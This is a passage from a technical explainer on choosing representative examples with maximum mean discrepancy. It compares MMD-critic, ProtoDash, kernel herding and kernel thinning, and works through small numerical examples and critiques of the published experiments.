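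The balance between the terms also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying every kernel value by the same positive constant doesn't change the ranking of prototype sets, but it can change which criticisms are chosen. The witness values are multiplied by that constant, while the log-determinants of all sets of a given size shift by the same amount. Halving the kernel on the five points reduces the score of point 2 to 0.004 and that of point 7 to 0.009, so point 7 becomes the second criticism. A Gaussian kernel conventionally gives each point a similarity of 1 to itself, but that convention is no reason to think this scale gives the right balance between bad representation and diversity.

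### Neglected groups and isolated points

One reviewer of the paper by Kim and colleagues thought the criticism step looked like an outlier-selection algorithm. The paper did not discuss the connection, and the reviewer called its baselines straw men because they all selected only prototypes. Another reviewer suggested that randomly chosen criticisms might have helped participants in the user study just as much. The talk lists several outlier-detection methods as related work but leaves a comparison with them to future experiments. Later guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, *Prototype and Criticism Models*, describes criticisms as outliers or edge cases, such as bulk buyers or one-time high-value customers in a set of transactions.

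The missing experiment leaves a gap, but we can work out from the formula which points the method favours. With 1,000 data points and a Gaussian kernel, a lone point far from everything else is similar only to itself, so its witness value is 1/1,000, or 0.001. In a tight group of 50 points with no prototype nearby, each member is similar to all 50, so its witness value is about 50/1,000, or 0.05. The witness term therefore favours any member of the group over the isolated point by a factor of about 50, the size of the group.

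More generally, a positive witness value at x cannot exceed μ_P(x), which measures how crowded the data are around x. Density-based outlier detectors flag points where μ_P(x) is low. Of the three candidates among the five points, such a detector would choose 7 first, whereas MMD-critic chooses it last.

Under-represented points are more like prototypes than outliers. The greedy search for the next prototype ranks candidates by μ_P(x) − μ_S(x)·m/(m + 1), which is almost the witness function when m is large. In the five-point example, 0 is both the first criticism and the point that MMD-critic would have selected as its third prototype. A criticism from an under-represented group is often a point that would have been the next prototype if the user had continued selecting them.

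The diversity term moves later choices towards outliers. Once the method has shown one member of the group of 50, adding a second member with a similarity of 0.9 to it would gain only 0.05 and incur a penalty of 1.66. An isolated point gains only 0.001 but incurs no penalty, because it resembles no earlier criticism. It therefore scores higher than a point from the main body of the data with a witness value of 0.01 and a similarity of 0.1 to one earlier criticism. A short list of criticisms may consist of neglected groups, but as the list grows it is likely to include more and more isolated points.

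A separate problem, unrelated to outliers, is that the objective uses the absolute value of the witness function, so it also rewards points in regions where the summary has too much mass. Suppose the 1,000 points form 25 tight, well-separated groups of 40, and MMD-critic selects ten prototypes, each from a different group. Points in the fifteen groups without a prototype have a witness value of 0.04, while points in the other ten have 0.04 − 0.10 = −0.06, which is larger in absolute value. The first ten criticisms will therefore all come from groups that already have a prototype, and each will be nearly identical to its group's prototype, because the diversity term compares criticisms only with one another. With equal groups, this happens whenever there are more than twice as many groups as prototypes. Keeping only positive witness values would prevent the problem, as would presenting the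 two signs separately, as Lloyd and Ghahramani did.

Research on classifiers also distinguishes odd individuals from neglected groups. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, scored training images by five measures of how well the dataset represents them, and learned most from the images on which the measures disagreed. Some images were memorised exceptions. Ordinary models classified them confidently even though they lay near a decision boundary, but models trained with added noise to protect privacy had trouble with them. Among pictures labelled as shirts, the memorised exceptions included items that looked like dresses or shorts. Other images belonged to uncommon submodes, which are real patterns with too few examples for a privacy-preserving model to learn.

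Carlini and colleagues got higher accuracy from the same number of training examples by training only on outliers, provided they first removed the erroneous and misleading ones. A reader of a summary similarly has to decide whether to ignore a criticism as a mistake or revise their picture of the data.

### What the criticisms look like in practice

The published examples include both sorts. Kim and colleagues ran MMD-critic on ImageNet photographs of two dog breeds, with each photograph represented by 2,048 numbers from an image-recognition network. For one breed, the first three criticisms were a dog in motion, a black-and-white photograph and another dog in motion. For the other, the first two were dogs in costumes, which Kim and colleagues describe as unusual but potentially frequent. Dogs in costumes sound like a neglected group, and a reader who knew only the prototypes would probably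 not have expected them. But Kim and colleagues do not report how many such photographs the dataset contains, so readers cannot tell whether they are a neglected group or a couple of oddities.

On the USPS handwritten digits, by contrast, the paper describes the criticisms as clearly capturing outliers. The figure shows a random sample of the criticisms rather than the first few selected, so this description is compatible with a method that starts with neglected groups and picks isolated points later.

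### A different definition in ProtoDash

ProtoDash, which gives each prototype its own weight, handles neglected groups another way. At each step it adds the candidate with the highest witness value relative to the current weighted summary. A point that MMD-critic might show as a criticism thus becomes a prototype, so Gurumoorthy and colleagues define criticisms differently, as the examples that are farthest from the prototypes or have the least weight. In an earlier abstract, they describe criticisms only as the lowest weighted prototypes.

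The two options can select quite different points, because a low-weight prototype is part of the summary and helps it match the data, while the farthest example may be outside the summary. Both are closer to outlier detection than the witness term is. If a tight, separate group of c points has one prototype, its best weight is about c/n, and a lone point selected as a prototype gets about 1/n. Sorting from the lowest weight up therefore puts the lone point ahead of the group of 50, the reverse of the witness term's order. Distance doesn't depend on how many points are in a group. On the five points, 0, 2 and 7 are each 1 away from the nearest prototype, so they tie under the distance rule.

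Gurumoorthy and colleagues compared their criticisms with MMD-critic's on MNIST, another set of handwritten digits, working within one digit at a time. They preferred their own because the 0s looked much worse and the bad 7s seemed to be in a better order. By that standard, the best criticism is the worst-written digit. People do agree about such things. When Carlini and colleagues showed 50 people the same grids of nine images from one class, agreement was 80 per cent on the least representative image and only 27 per cent on the most representative. But nobody can tell by looking at a badly written 0 whether it is the only one of its kind or one of several hundred.

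## What do weights add?

MMD-critic's prototypes all count equally, so on the handwritten digits it needs many near-identical 1s to match how common that digit is. If each prototype has its own weight, a single heavily weighted 1 can replace most of them and leave room for digits that vary more. Chanda and colleagues, who prefer equal weights, describe the weights in such summaries as the relative importance of each example. A weight of 0.3 usually does not mean 30 per cent of the data, though many readers will take it that way.

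### The best weights for fixed prototypes

Suppose the prototypes z₁, …, zₘ are already fixed. Let K be the matrix of similarities among them, and let b be the list of mean-embedding values at the prototypes, so that bⱼ = μ_P(zⱼ). The squared MMD is then a quadratic function of the weights:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(w)=\|\mu_P\|^2-2\,w^{\top}b+w^{\top}Kw .$$

Setting its derivatives to zero gives Kw = b. If no feature vector of a prototype is a combination of the others, K has an inverse, and

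$$w=K^{-1}b,\qquad \mathrm{MMD}^2=\|\mu_P\|^2-b^{\top}K^{-1}b .$$

Mehraban and Pichler (2025) derive both formulas in *Quantization Of Probability Measures In Maximum Mean Discrepancy Distance*. The left side of Kw = b is the summary's mean embedding evaluated at each prototype, so the best weights make the witness function zero at every prototype.

This formula can produce negative weights. Suppose all the data lie at the point 2, and the only available prototypes are 0 and 1. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1, the best weights are about −0.37 on 0 and 0.83 on 1. The bump centred on 1 extends equally to both sides, but the data lie only to its right, so subtracting a smaller bump at 0 removes some of the excess on the left. The squared MMD is 0.547, compared with 0.632 for the best weight on 1 alone. The point 0 improves the fit by cancelling part of the bump at 1, so a reader who took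 it as an example of the data would be misled.

For this reason ProtoDash requires every weight to be at least zero. The best non-negative weights have no general formula, but finding them is a quadratic programme, a standard type of optimisation problem with fast solvers. At the solution, the witness function is zero at each prototype with a positive weight, and zero or negative at each prototype with zero weight, where the summary already has enough mass. Deleting the negative weights isn't enough. In the example, keeping the weight of 0.83 on the point 1 gives a squared MMD of 0.682, while refitting it to 0.607 gives 0.632.

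The third case also requires the weights to sum to one. A Lagrange multiplier handles the sum and gives

$$w=K^{-1}b+\frac{1-s}{\mathbf 1^{\top}K^{-1}\mathbf 1}\,K^{-1}\mathbf 1 ,$$

where s is the sum of the unconstrained weights and **1** is a vector of ones. The squared MMD rises by (1 − s)²/(**1**ᵀK⁻¹**1**), which Mehraban and Pichler describe as the cost of insisting on a probability measure. But the formula controls only the sum. In the example it gives weights of about −0.10 and 1.10, which are not probabilities. Imposing both conditions again takes a quadratic programme, and here the solution puts all the weight on the point 1.

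The table below applies these rules to the five points 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7, with 1 and 6 as prototypes. The unconstrained weights are already positive, so the first two cases give the same weights.

| Weights | On 1 | On 6 | Sum | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.092 |
| Best non-negative | 0.443 | 0.321 | 0.764 | 0.057 |
| Best non-negative with sum one | 0.561 | 0.439 | 1.000 | 0.085 |
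| Best non-negative, then rescaled | 0.579 | 0.421 | 1.000 | 0.086 |
| Group shares | 0.600 | 0.400 | 1.000 | 0.088 |

Free weights cut the squared MMD from 0.092 to 0.057, but only about a fifth of that improvement comes from letting the two weights differ. The rest comes from letting them add up to less than one.

### Why a weight is not a share of the data

The left-hand group holds 60 per cent of the data, but its prototype has a weight of 0.443. Because the prototypes 1 and 6 have almost no similarity, each one's weight is the value of the mean embedding at that point. This equals the group's share of the data multiplied by its average similarity to the prototype, which is 0.6 × 0.738 for the left-hand group and 0.4 × 0.803 for the right-hand group. The feature vectors of a group's points have different directions, so their average is shorter than any one of them, and a single prototype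 matches it best with a reduced weight. The reduction is larger when the group is more spread out.

The missing 0.24 therefore doesn't correspond to any neglected group, but it does distort averages. A function equal to 1 at all five points has an average of 1, but the best non-negative weights give 0.764. For a function equal to 1 on the right-hand group and 0 elsewhere, the true average is 0.4. Equal weights give 0.5, the best non-negative weights give 0.321, and the rescaled ones give 0.421. The rescaled weights are the most accurate here, even though their squared MMD is 50% higher than that of the best non-negative weights. To find what share of the data each prototype stands for, one can assign every data point to its most similar prototype and count, which here gives exactly 0.6 and 0.4.

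A prototype's weight also depends on which other prototypes are in the summary. Adding 7 to a summary made up of 1 and 6 lowers the best weight on 6 from 0.321 to 0.200, although the data have not changed. When prototypes are very similar, the split of weight between them can be almost arbitrary. If two prototypes have a similarity of 0.99, raising the mean embedding by 0.001 at one and lowering it by 0.001 at the other moves 0.1 of weight from the second to the first, with hardly any effect on the MMD. A low weight may therefore belong to a rare kind of point or to a common one with a close neighbour in the summary, which also makes it harder to use low weights to find criticisms.

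### Choosing the prototypes and weights together

The final version of the ProtoDash paper has a new title and a fourth author. In it, Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights*, score a set S of prototypes by the best fit that non-negative weights can achieve:

$$F(S)=\|\mu_P\|^2-\min_{w\ge 0}\mathrm{MMD}^2(w).$$

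Their objective is half of this, which doesn't affect the choice of prototypes. An empty summary has F = 0. Adding a prototype can never lower F, because the new prototype can be given a weight of zero. F therefore has two of the properties that MMD-critic's objective lacked, and it has them for every kernel and bandwidth.

The slower of their two algorithms, ProtoGreedy, tries each remaining candidate in turn. It adds the candidate to the current prototypes, solves the quadratic programme for all the weights, and records F. It then keeps the candidate with the highest value and starts again. ProtoDash avoids most of these quadratic programmes:

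1. For every candidate u, compute the gradient g(u) = μ_P(u) − Σ wⱼk(zⱼ, u), which is the witness function for the current weighted summary. With no prototypes yet, this is just μ_P(u).
2. Add the candidate with the largest gradient.
3. Refit the weights of all the prototypes, old and new, by solving one quadratic programme.
4. Repeat until the summary has the required size or F rises by less than a chosen threshold.

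The gradient is the rate at which F starts to rise as u gains weight. Kernel herding, an older way of building equal-weight summaries, follows nearly the same rule without refitting the weights. If no candidate has a positive gradient, adding another prototype with a non-negative weight cannot improve the fit.

On the five points, ProtoDash makes these choices.

| Prototypes so far | g(0) | g(1) | g(2) | g(6) | g(7) | Squared MMD after refitting |
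|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.348 | **0.443** | 0.348 | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0.161 |
| 1 | 0.080 | – | 0.080 | **0.321** | 0.321 | 0.057 |
| 1, 6 | 0.080 | – | 0.080 | – | **0.126** | 0.032 |

Equal weights kept MMD-critic from choosing 7 at the third step, but ProtoDash can add it and divide the right-hand group's mass between 6 and 7. The resulting weights are about 0.443, 0.200 and 0.200, and no other set of three prototypes has a lower squared MMD. At four prototypes, ProtoDash is again limited because it never removes a prototype. The best set is {0, 2, 6, 7}, with a squared MMD of 0.014, but ProtoDash has already chosen 1 and reaches only 0.022.

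ProtoGreedy makes the same first three choices, but the two algorithms can choose differently. When refitting leaves all the weights non-negative, adding u raises F by g(u)²/d², where d is the distance from u's feature vector to the nearest linear combination of the prototypes' vectors. ProtoDash compares only the gradients g(u). Suppose one candidate has a gradient of 0.10 and no similarity to any prototype, while another has a gradient of 0.09 and a similarity of 0.6 to one prototype. The first would raise F by 0.0100 and the second by 0.0127, so ProtoGreedy picks the second and ProtoDash picks the first.

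Gurumoorthy and colleagues show that ProtoDash instead maximises a lower bound on the increase in F, namely the increase available if the old weights stay fixed. This holds when every point has a similarity of 1 to itself, as with a Gaussian kernel. Users would have to normalise a kernel whose self-similarities vary for this to hold.

With this shortcut, ProtoDash solves 200 quadratic programmes to select 200 prototypes from 1,500 candidates, whereas ProtoGreedy solves about 280,000. Both methods still have to compare every candidate with every point in the target set, as MMD-critic does.

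### Nearly diminishing returns

F is monotone but not submodular. Starting from the single prototype 1, adding either 0 or 2 alone lowers the squared MMD by about 0.010. Adding both lowers it by 0.032, more than the two separate reductions combined. Adding only 0 shifts the left-hand group's mass too far to the left, and adding 2 as well restores the balance.

Weak submodularity limits how large such an effect can be. For a current set L and a set S of possible additions, the submodularity ratio compares the separate gains with the joint gain:

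$$\gamma_{L,S}=\frac{\sum_{u\in S}\left[F(L\cup\{u\})-F(L)\right]}{F(L\cup S)-F(L)} .$$

In the example, the ratio is about 0.020/0.032, or 0.63. A function is submodular exactly when this ratio is never below 1, and weakly submodular when it stays above some positive number. In a guarantee about m prototypes, γ is the smallest ratio over all sets L within the greedy selection and all sets S of at most m other points.

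The classical argument for greedy selection then needs only one change. The separate gains from the m members of the best set now add up to at least γ times the remaining gap, so each greedy step closes at least γ/m of it instead of 1/m. After m steps ProtoGreedy has

$$F(\text{greedy})\ge\left(1-e^{-\gamma}\right)F(\text{best}).$$

With γ = 1 this is the familiar 63 per cent.

*Submodular meets Spectral* (Das and Kempe, 2011) introduced the ratio to study the statistical problem of choosing a few variables whose weighted combination best predicts another variable. Weighted prototype selection has the same form if negative weights are allowed. The prototypes' feature vectors replace the predictors, the mean embedding replaces the variable to predict, and K replaces the correlation matrix. ProtoGreedy corresponds to forward regression, which refits the model with each candidate variable. ProtoDash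 corresponds to orthogonal matching pursuit, which picks the variable most closely aligned with what the current model leaves unexplained. *Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (Elenberg, Khanna and colleagues, 2016) extended the results from regression to any objective whose curvature has suitable upper and lower limits. Gurumoorthy and colleagues then had to reprove them for non-negative weights, because the earlier proofs rely on gradients that vanish at the optimum.

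ProtoDash's guarantee depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix. For a matrix K, this is the smallest value of cᵀKc over all vectors c of length 1. It is zero when some feature vector is a combination of the others, and small when one nearly is. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue that occurs among the kernel matrices of all sets of 2m candidates. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is

$$F(\text{ProtoDash})\ge\left(1-e^{-\lambda}\right)F(\text{best}).$$

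To prove this, let g be the largest gradient at some step. Giving that candidate a weight of g, with the other weights unchanged, raises F by g², and refitting the weights cannot lower F. Adding all the members of the best set at once would raise F by at most the sum of their squared positive gradients divided by λ, which is at most mg²/λ. Each step therefore closes at least λ/m of the gap between F and the best set's value.

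An earlier version of the paper by Gurumoorthy and colleagues has a weaker guarantee, with two extra factors in the exponent: three quarters and the submodularity ratio γ. If the smallest eigenvalue is 0.2 and nothing more is known about γ, the earlier guarantee is about 3 per cent of the best F and the final one is about 18 per cent.

### When the kernel matrix is nearly singular

The kernel matrix of two points with similarity s has a smallest eigenvalue of 1 − s. A single pair of candidates with a similarity of 0.99 therefore limits λ to at most 0.01, and ProtoDash's guarantee to about 1 per cent of the best F. An exact duplicate reduces both to zero. This happens even if the pair is in a region that contributes little to the summary. Real datasets contain many near-duplicates, and a wider bandwidth makes more pairs similar, so the guaranteed fraction will often be close to zero.

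Even the five well-spaced points show the effect. For two prototypes, λ is about 0.21, so ProtoDash is guaranteed only 19 per cent of the best F, although it finds the best pair. This ensures only a squared MMD below 0.301, while a single prototype already achieves 0.161. As with MMD-critic, the guarantee becomes strong only when the bandwidth is so small that the choice of prototypes barely matters.

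The Gaussian kernel meets MMD-critic's condition only at tiny bandwidths, but DEEL's *Prototypes*, a documentation page for a library that implements all three algorithms, omits this restriction. The page also lists 1 − e⁻¹ for MMD-critic beside 1 − e^(−γ) for ProtoGreedy. These fractions refer to different objectives, so they are no reason to regard MMD-critic as the safer choice.

Experiments on problems small enough to solve exactly provide better evidence for greedy selection. Das and Kempe selected up to eight predictors of Boston house prices from 15 features, and of national life expectancy from 29 World Bank indicators. Although both correlation matrices were nearly singular, forward regression was optimal or close to it, and orthogonal matching pursuit was only slightly worse. The submodularity ratio was above 0.2 and, on average, almost five times the smallest eigenvalue. But it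 was mostly below 0.4, and a ratio of 0.4 guarantees only about 33 per cent of the optimum.

Das and Kempe narrowed the gap further by ignoring sets of variables that would improve the current fit by no more than a fifth. The ratio then rose to 0.8 or higher, so the worst departures from diminishing returns came from additions that improved the fit little. Their regressions had at most 29 variables and no sign constraint. The results make it plausible that ProtoDash usually does much better than its guarantee, but they don't establish this for thousands of images or customers.

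### Representing one dataset with examples from another

ProtoDash can represent one dataset (the target set) with examples from another (the candidate set). It computes μ_P from the target set and takes the prototypes, and hence K, from the candidate set, while the rest of the algorithm stays the same.

Suppose the target set contains only 6 and 7, and the candidates are all five points. ProtoDash selects 6 and 7, gives each a weight of 0.5, and matches the target exactly. Every other candidate then has a gradient of zero. An equal-weight summary with three prototypes would have to put a third of its mass on the left-hand group, which the target doesn't contain.

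Now suppose the candidates are only 0, 1 and 2. The best non-negative summary puts a weight of about 0.0002 on the point 2 and none on the others, and the squared MMD stays at 0.803, the value for an empty summary. The tiny weight shows that the candidates do not cover the target. People often divide the weights by their sum before displaying them, which here would turn 0.0002 into 1 and make the point 2 look like a perfect representative. Rescaled weights should therefore appear with the MMD or the original sum.

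Gurumoorthy and colleagues propose this kind of selection for when a model has to work on a population that differs from most of its training data. Two of their three main experiments involve this situation.

### What the experiments measured

The first experiment used two years of online records from a large retailer, covering about 80 million customers, about 2 million of them in a loyalty group. Gurumoorthy and colleagues trained a model that used attributes such as location, number of visits and brand preferences to predict how much a customer would spend. They trained it on 2016 data from the whole loyalty group and from about 1.5 million regular customers whom ProtoDash selected to represent that group. They tested it on the 2015 records of 9,878 people who were regular customers that year and joined the loyalty group in 2016.

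The model had a lower prediction error with ProtoDash's selection than with all the regular customers or with selections by MMD-critic, K-medoids and other baselines. ProtoGreedy did about as well but took more than three times as long. A baseline that chose customers at random and then fitted their weights by the same method did worse, so the weights alone don't account for the result.

The comparison with MMD-critic is less informative because MMD-critic normally represents the candidates and does not use the target. The earlier version by Gurumoorthy and colleagues includes a fairer test, in which MMD-critic is adapted to target the loyalty group too. The adaptation helped, but MMD-critic's error was still more than twice ProtoDash's. The earlier version also states that the prediction model received the prototypes' weights during training, which the final version omits. Some of ProtoDash's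 advantage may therefore come from training with weights rather than from a better choice of customers.

The retailer's experts confirmed that 83 of the 100 regular customers with the highest weights joined the loyalty group in 2017. If the 9,878 people were all those who switched a year earlier, only about one regular customer in 8,000 switched that year, so 83 in 100 is far beyond chance. ProtoDash clearly found people who resembled loyalty members. But the prototypes' weighted average number of visits was in the top 1 per cent for regular customers, and their weighted average spending was in the top 2 per cent. Ranking customers by visits alone might also have found many future members, and the paper does not report that comparison.

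The earlier version presents this result under the heading "human evaluation", and the final version changes the heading to "qualitative evaluation". The new label is more accurate, since the experts confirmed an outcome and did not use the prototypes to understand anything. The 1.5 million selected customers are training data, far too many for anyone to read. By the paper's complexity formula, refitting the weights for that many prototypes would take on the order of 10²⁴ operations, so the experiment presumably relied on a shortcut that is missing from the description of the algorithm.

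The second experiment used the MNIST handwritten digits to test how well each method adapts to a target that differs from the candidate set. The candidate set was a random sample of 1,500 images. Gurumoorthy and colleagues built target sets of 5,420 images each, ranging from an even mix of all ten digits to sets in which a single digit made up 30, 50, 70, 90 or 100 per cent of the images. Each method selected 200 prototypes, and a nearest-prototype classifier then labelled the target images. The results are averages over 100 resamplings.

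On the even mix of digits, ProtoDash was slightly less accurate than K-medoids. As one digit came to dominate the target, ProtoDash's accuracy rose sharply, while that of its closest competitors hardly changed. Part of this rise is automatic, because when every target image is a 3, a classifier with only 3s as prototypes labels all of them correctly, however badly those prototypes represent the different ways of writing a 3. The standard baselines were also at a disadvantage because they had no information about the target. The adapted MMD-critic in the earlier version had this information, and it was more accurate than the standard MMD-critic but still less accurate than ProtoDash.

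According to the paper, when the target contained only one digit, ProtoDash picked almost exclusively images of that digit and gave them all the weight. But a random sample of 1,500 images has only about 150 of each digit, so 200 prototypes cannot all show the same one, and the claim makes better sense for the weight than for the number of images. In a further test, selecting two or three times as many prototypes as needed and keeping those with the highest weights increased the proportion showing the target digit. This is good evidence that the weights identify relevant examples in another dataset. There is much less evidence on how the prototypes look to a reader. The authors judged the top three 8s from ProtoDash more appealing than MMD-critic's because their strokes were unbroken, but a summary faithful to the data may need to include some broken 8s.

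The third experiment used 40 health questionnaires from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for 2013–14, all answered by the same 5,924 people, on subjects such as diet, income and depression. For each questionnaire, Gurumoorthy and colleagues selected ten respondents as prototypes and measured how well they represented the answers to each of the other 39. They then ranked the questionnaires by how well their prototypes represented the others on average. A public-health expert who hoped to send out fewer questionnaires had separately listed the ten most important, and the rankings by ProtoDash and ProtoGreedy overlapped with this list more than the other methods' rankings did. Two random lists of ten from the 40 would share 2.5 questionnaires on average. Agreement with one expert's list is modest support for the ranking, and it doesn't show whether the expert learned anything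 from the prototypes.

The paper draws bolder conclusions from individual pairs of questionnaires. The prototypes from the early-childhood questionnaire best represented the answers about income, followed by those from the occupation questionnaire. Gurumoorthy and colleagues conclude from this that early childhood affects income most, and cite a magazine article on declining social mobility as validation. But the method measures only whether ten people chosen for their answers on one subject also cover the range of answers on another. They could do so because both sets of answers vary with age or family background, even if neither affects the other.

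The paper's reading of the demographic questionnaire has a similar problem. That questionnaire's prototypes represented several questionnaires related to health and financial stress especially well, and many of the most heavily weighted prototypes were white Americans with at most a two-year college degree. The paper connects this with reports of rising death rates in that group. But a weight mainly reflects how many respondents resemble the prototype and how closely, so it can be high simply because such people are common in the survey.

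## How few prototypes are enough?

The guarantees for MMD-critic and ProtoDash compare a greedy summary with the best one of the same size, so they don't establish how small the greedy summary's MMD will be. Dwivedi and Mackey (2021), in *Kernel Thinning*, point out that adding prototypes doesn't fix this. Even where those guarantees hold, each still allows a squared MMD of about 37 per cent of ‖μ_P‖², however many prototypes the summary has. To decide how many are enough, we need to know how the MMD falls as m grows, and how well m randomly chosen points would do.

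### The random baseline

Suppose we draw m points independently from the dataset. Each point's feature vector has expected value μ_P, and its expected squared distance from μ_P is

$$C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n k(x_i,x_i)-\|\mu_P\|^2 .$$

The errors of independent draws are uncorrelated, so the average of m draws has an expected squared error of C/m, where C is the expected squared error of a single draw. The typical MMD is therefore about √(C/m), and halving it takes four times as many points. With a Gaussian kernel, C is below 1 whatever the dimension of the data.

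A random subset has no repeats, which helps slightly. Carrell, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Rank Thinning*, give its exact expected value:

$$\mathbb E\left[\mathrm{MMD}^2\right]=\frac Cm\cdot\frac{n-m}{n-1}.$$

For the five points 0, 1, 2, 6 and 7, C is 0.644. The expected squared MMD is 0.644 for one randomly chosen point, 0.241 for two, 0.107 for three and 0.040 for four. The corresponding values for MMD-critic's summaries are 0.471, 0.092, 0.083 and 0.041. MMD-critic does far better than random selection with two prototypes and very slightly worse with four. Its four-prototype summary leaves out the point 2, and leaving out the point 1 instead would have given 0.029.

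### What greedy selection always achieves

Greedy selection cannot be much worse than this baseline. Let E = m(μ_P − μ_S) be the accumulated error of an equal-weight summary. Adding a point z changes it to E + μ_P − φ(z). If z were drawn at random from the dataset, the expected squared length of E would rise by exactly C. A greedy method that can repeat points picks the z that minimises the new length, so the squared length rises by at most C per step, and the squared MMD after m steps is at most C/m. MMD-critic cannot repeat a point, so the average must be over the unchosen points, which gives a slightly weaker bound of (1 + ‖μ_P‖²)/m with a Gaussian kernel.

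A similar argument covers ProtoDash. At its refitted weights, the squared MMD equals the average of the witness function over the data, so it is no larger than the largest gradient g. The next prototype lowers the squared MMD by at least g². If the current value is a, the next is at most a − a², which means that 1/a rises by at least 1 at every step. Hence

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\le\frac{1}{m+1/\|\mu_P\|^2}.$$

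Both bounds on the squared MMD hold at any bandwidth, even when the data contain near-duplicates, as long as every target point is also a candidate. But with m prototypes they shrink only as 1/m, the same rate as random sampling.

### Kernel herding and the faster rate

Chen, Welling and Smola (2010), in *Super-Samples from Kernel Herding*, reported a much better rate, with the MMD itself falling as 1/m. Ten times as many points would then cut the error by ten instead of by about three. Their method keeps a running function w:

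1. Start with w = μ_P.
2. Choose the point x at which w is largest.
3. Add μ_P to w, subtract k(x, ·), and return to step 2.

After m choices, herding picks the point x that maximises μ_P(x) − s(x)/(m + 1), where s(x) is the total similarity of x to the points chosen so far. With a Gaussian kernel, this ranks candidates exactly as MMD-critic does, except that herding may choose the same point more than once.

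The running function w equals μ_P + m(μ_P − μ_S), so the MMD is ‖w − μ_P‖/m. If the length of w stays bounded, the MMD must fall as 1/m. Chen and colleagues prove that the length does stay bounded if a ball of some radius ε around μ_P fits inside the set of all weighted averages of feature vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Then, once w is longer than about 2/ε, there is always a data point whose feature vector points far enough in the direction of w that subtracting it stops w from growing.

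On the five points, herding chooses 1, 6, 0, 7 and 2, which is the whole dataset. This returns w to μ_P, and the cycle starts again. After 1, 6 and 11 choices, the MMD is 0.686, 0.114 and 0.062, which is 0.686/m each time. Herding therefore achieves the fast rate here, but it does so by cycling through the dataset repeatedly, which is no use in a summary.

This is because the ball's radius is only about 1/n when the n points have no similarity to one another. The proof then only guarantees an MMD below roughly 2n/m, which is useless until m exceeds n. For m up to n, m distinct prototypes have a squared MMD of 1/m − 1/n, the same as a random subset of m points.

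The ball doesn't exist for a continuous distribution and an infinite-dimensional feature space, such as the Gaussian kernel's. According to Dwivedi and Mackey, Bach and colleagues showed in 2012 that Chen and colleagues' condition fails for every infinite-dimensional kernel. Chen and colleagues had thought it held whenever the distribution had mass everywhere. Without the ball, the best guarantee known for herding is an error that falls as 1/√m, the same as for random draws. Herding often does better in practice. In a test by Chen and colleagues on a five-dimensional mixture of 100 Gaussians, the errors in the first three moments and in a sine function all fell at close to 1/m.

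### Step sizes, weights and candidate sets

Bach and colleagues also recognised herding as a case of the conditional-gradient method, or Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which minimises a convex function over a convex set. Here the function is the squared MMD, and the set contains all weighted averages of feature vectors. At each step the algorithm replaces the function with its linear approximation at the current summary. The single data point with the highest witness value minimises this approximation, so the algorithm moves the summary a fraction of the way towards it. Using a fraction of 1/m at step m keeps all the weights equal, while using 2/(m + 1) gives later prototypes more weight.

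Pronzato compares these choices in *Performance analysis of greedy algorithms for minimising a Maximum Mean Discrepancy*. For equal weights, his general bound on the squared MMD falls as (log m)/m. For the larger steps, and for methods that refit all the weights after every choice, it falls as 1/m. None of these bounds is better than the rate for random sampling, but his experiments suggest that most of them are pessimistic.

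In experiments, the methods also rank in the opposite order to their bounds. Pronzato selected up to 1,000 points from 131,072 candidates to represent a uniform distribution on a square. Herding with equal weights had a lower MMD throughout than herding with the larger steps. Choosing the best step size each time never did better than equal weights and did worst of all in long runs. Refitting the weights, with their sum fixed at one, made little difference up to about 30 points but clearly helped after that. On a mixture of three Gaussians, though, it was only marginally better than equal weights even at 200 points. Letting the sum vary gave a large improvement, with the sum settling at 0.834. Pronzato recommends refitting only when m is small, because it takes time proportional to m², while equal weights take time proportional to m.

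Teymur, Gorham and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Quantisation of Probability Measures Using Maximum Mean Discrepancy*, prove a bound for equal-weight selection that also covers candidates from outside the target set:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\le M^2+B^2\,\frac{1+\log m}{m}.$$

M is the MMD of the best summary that can use all the candidates, with non-negative weights that sum to one. B is ‖μ_P‖ plus the largest norm of a candidate's feature vector, so it is at most 2 for a Gaussian kernel. The error cannot fall below M, however many prototypes are used. If the error levels off well above zero, reducing it further requires a better candidate set.

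They also tried choosing several points at once. With 12 points to represent a mixture of three Gaussians, the one-at-a-time method put its first three near the three peaks, and the fourth made the match worse. Choosing four at a time gave a better summary, and choosing all 12 together gave the best of the three. The bound is the same in every case, so it cannot explain the gain. Each joint choice requires solving an integer programme, which is practical only for moderate numbers of candidates and points.

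### Halving the dataset instead

Dwivedi and Mackey obtained a provably faster rate by removing points instead of adding them. Split the n data points into two equal halves, A and B. The MMD between A and the whole dataset is

$$\frac1n\left\|\sum_{x\in A}\phi(x)-\sum_{x\in B}\phi(x)\right\| .$$

If each point joins a half at random, the difference between the sums has length about √n, so the MMD is about 1/√n. Kernel thinning goes through the points in pairs and sends one member of each pair to each half, choosing at random but favouring the assignment that keeps the running difference small. The difference then grows very slowly with n, and the MMD of each half is close to 1/n.

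The method repeatedly halves the set of points. Each round adds about twice as much error as the one before, so the last round contributes the most, and a summary of m points ends with an MMD of about 1/m. The method then refines the best of the subsets it has produced. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it reduces a million points to 1,000 with an MMD of about 0.001, compared with about 0.03 for 1,000 random points. If the million points are a sample, their MMD from the population is also about 0.001, so the 1,000 selected points represent the population almost as well as the full million.

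The constants grow with the dimension d of the data, and this is partly unavoidable. Dwivedi and Mackey cite a result by Phillips and Tai that, with the Gaussian and similar kernels, every equal-weight summary of m points for some datasets has an MMD of at least the order of 1/√m or √d/m, whichever is smaller. √d/m is smaller only when m exceeds d. So for images of 256 pixels, no equal-weight method can guarantee a better rate than random sampling on every dataset until it has selected a few hundred images.

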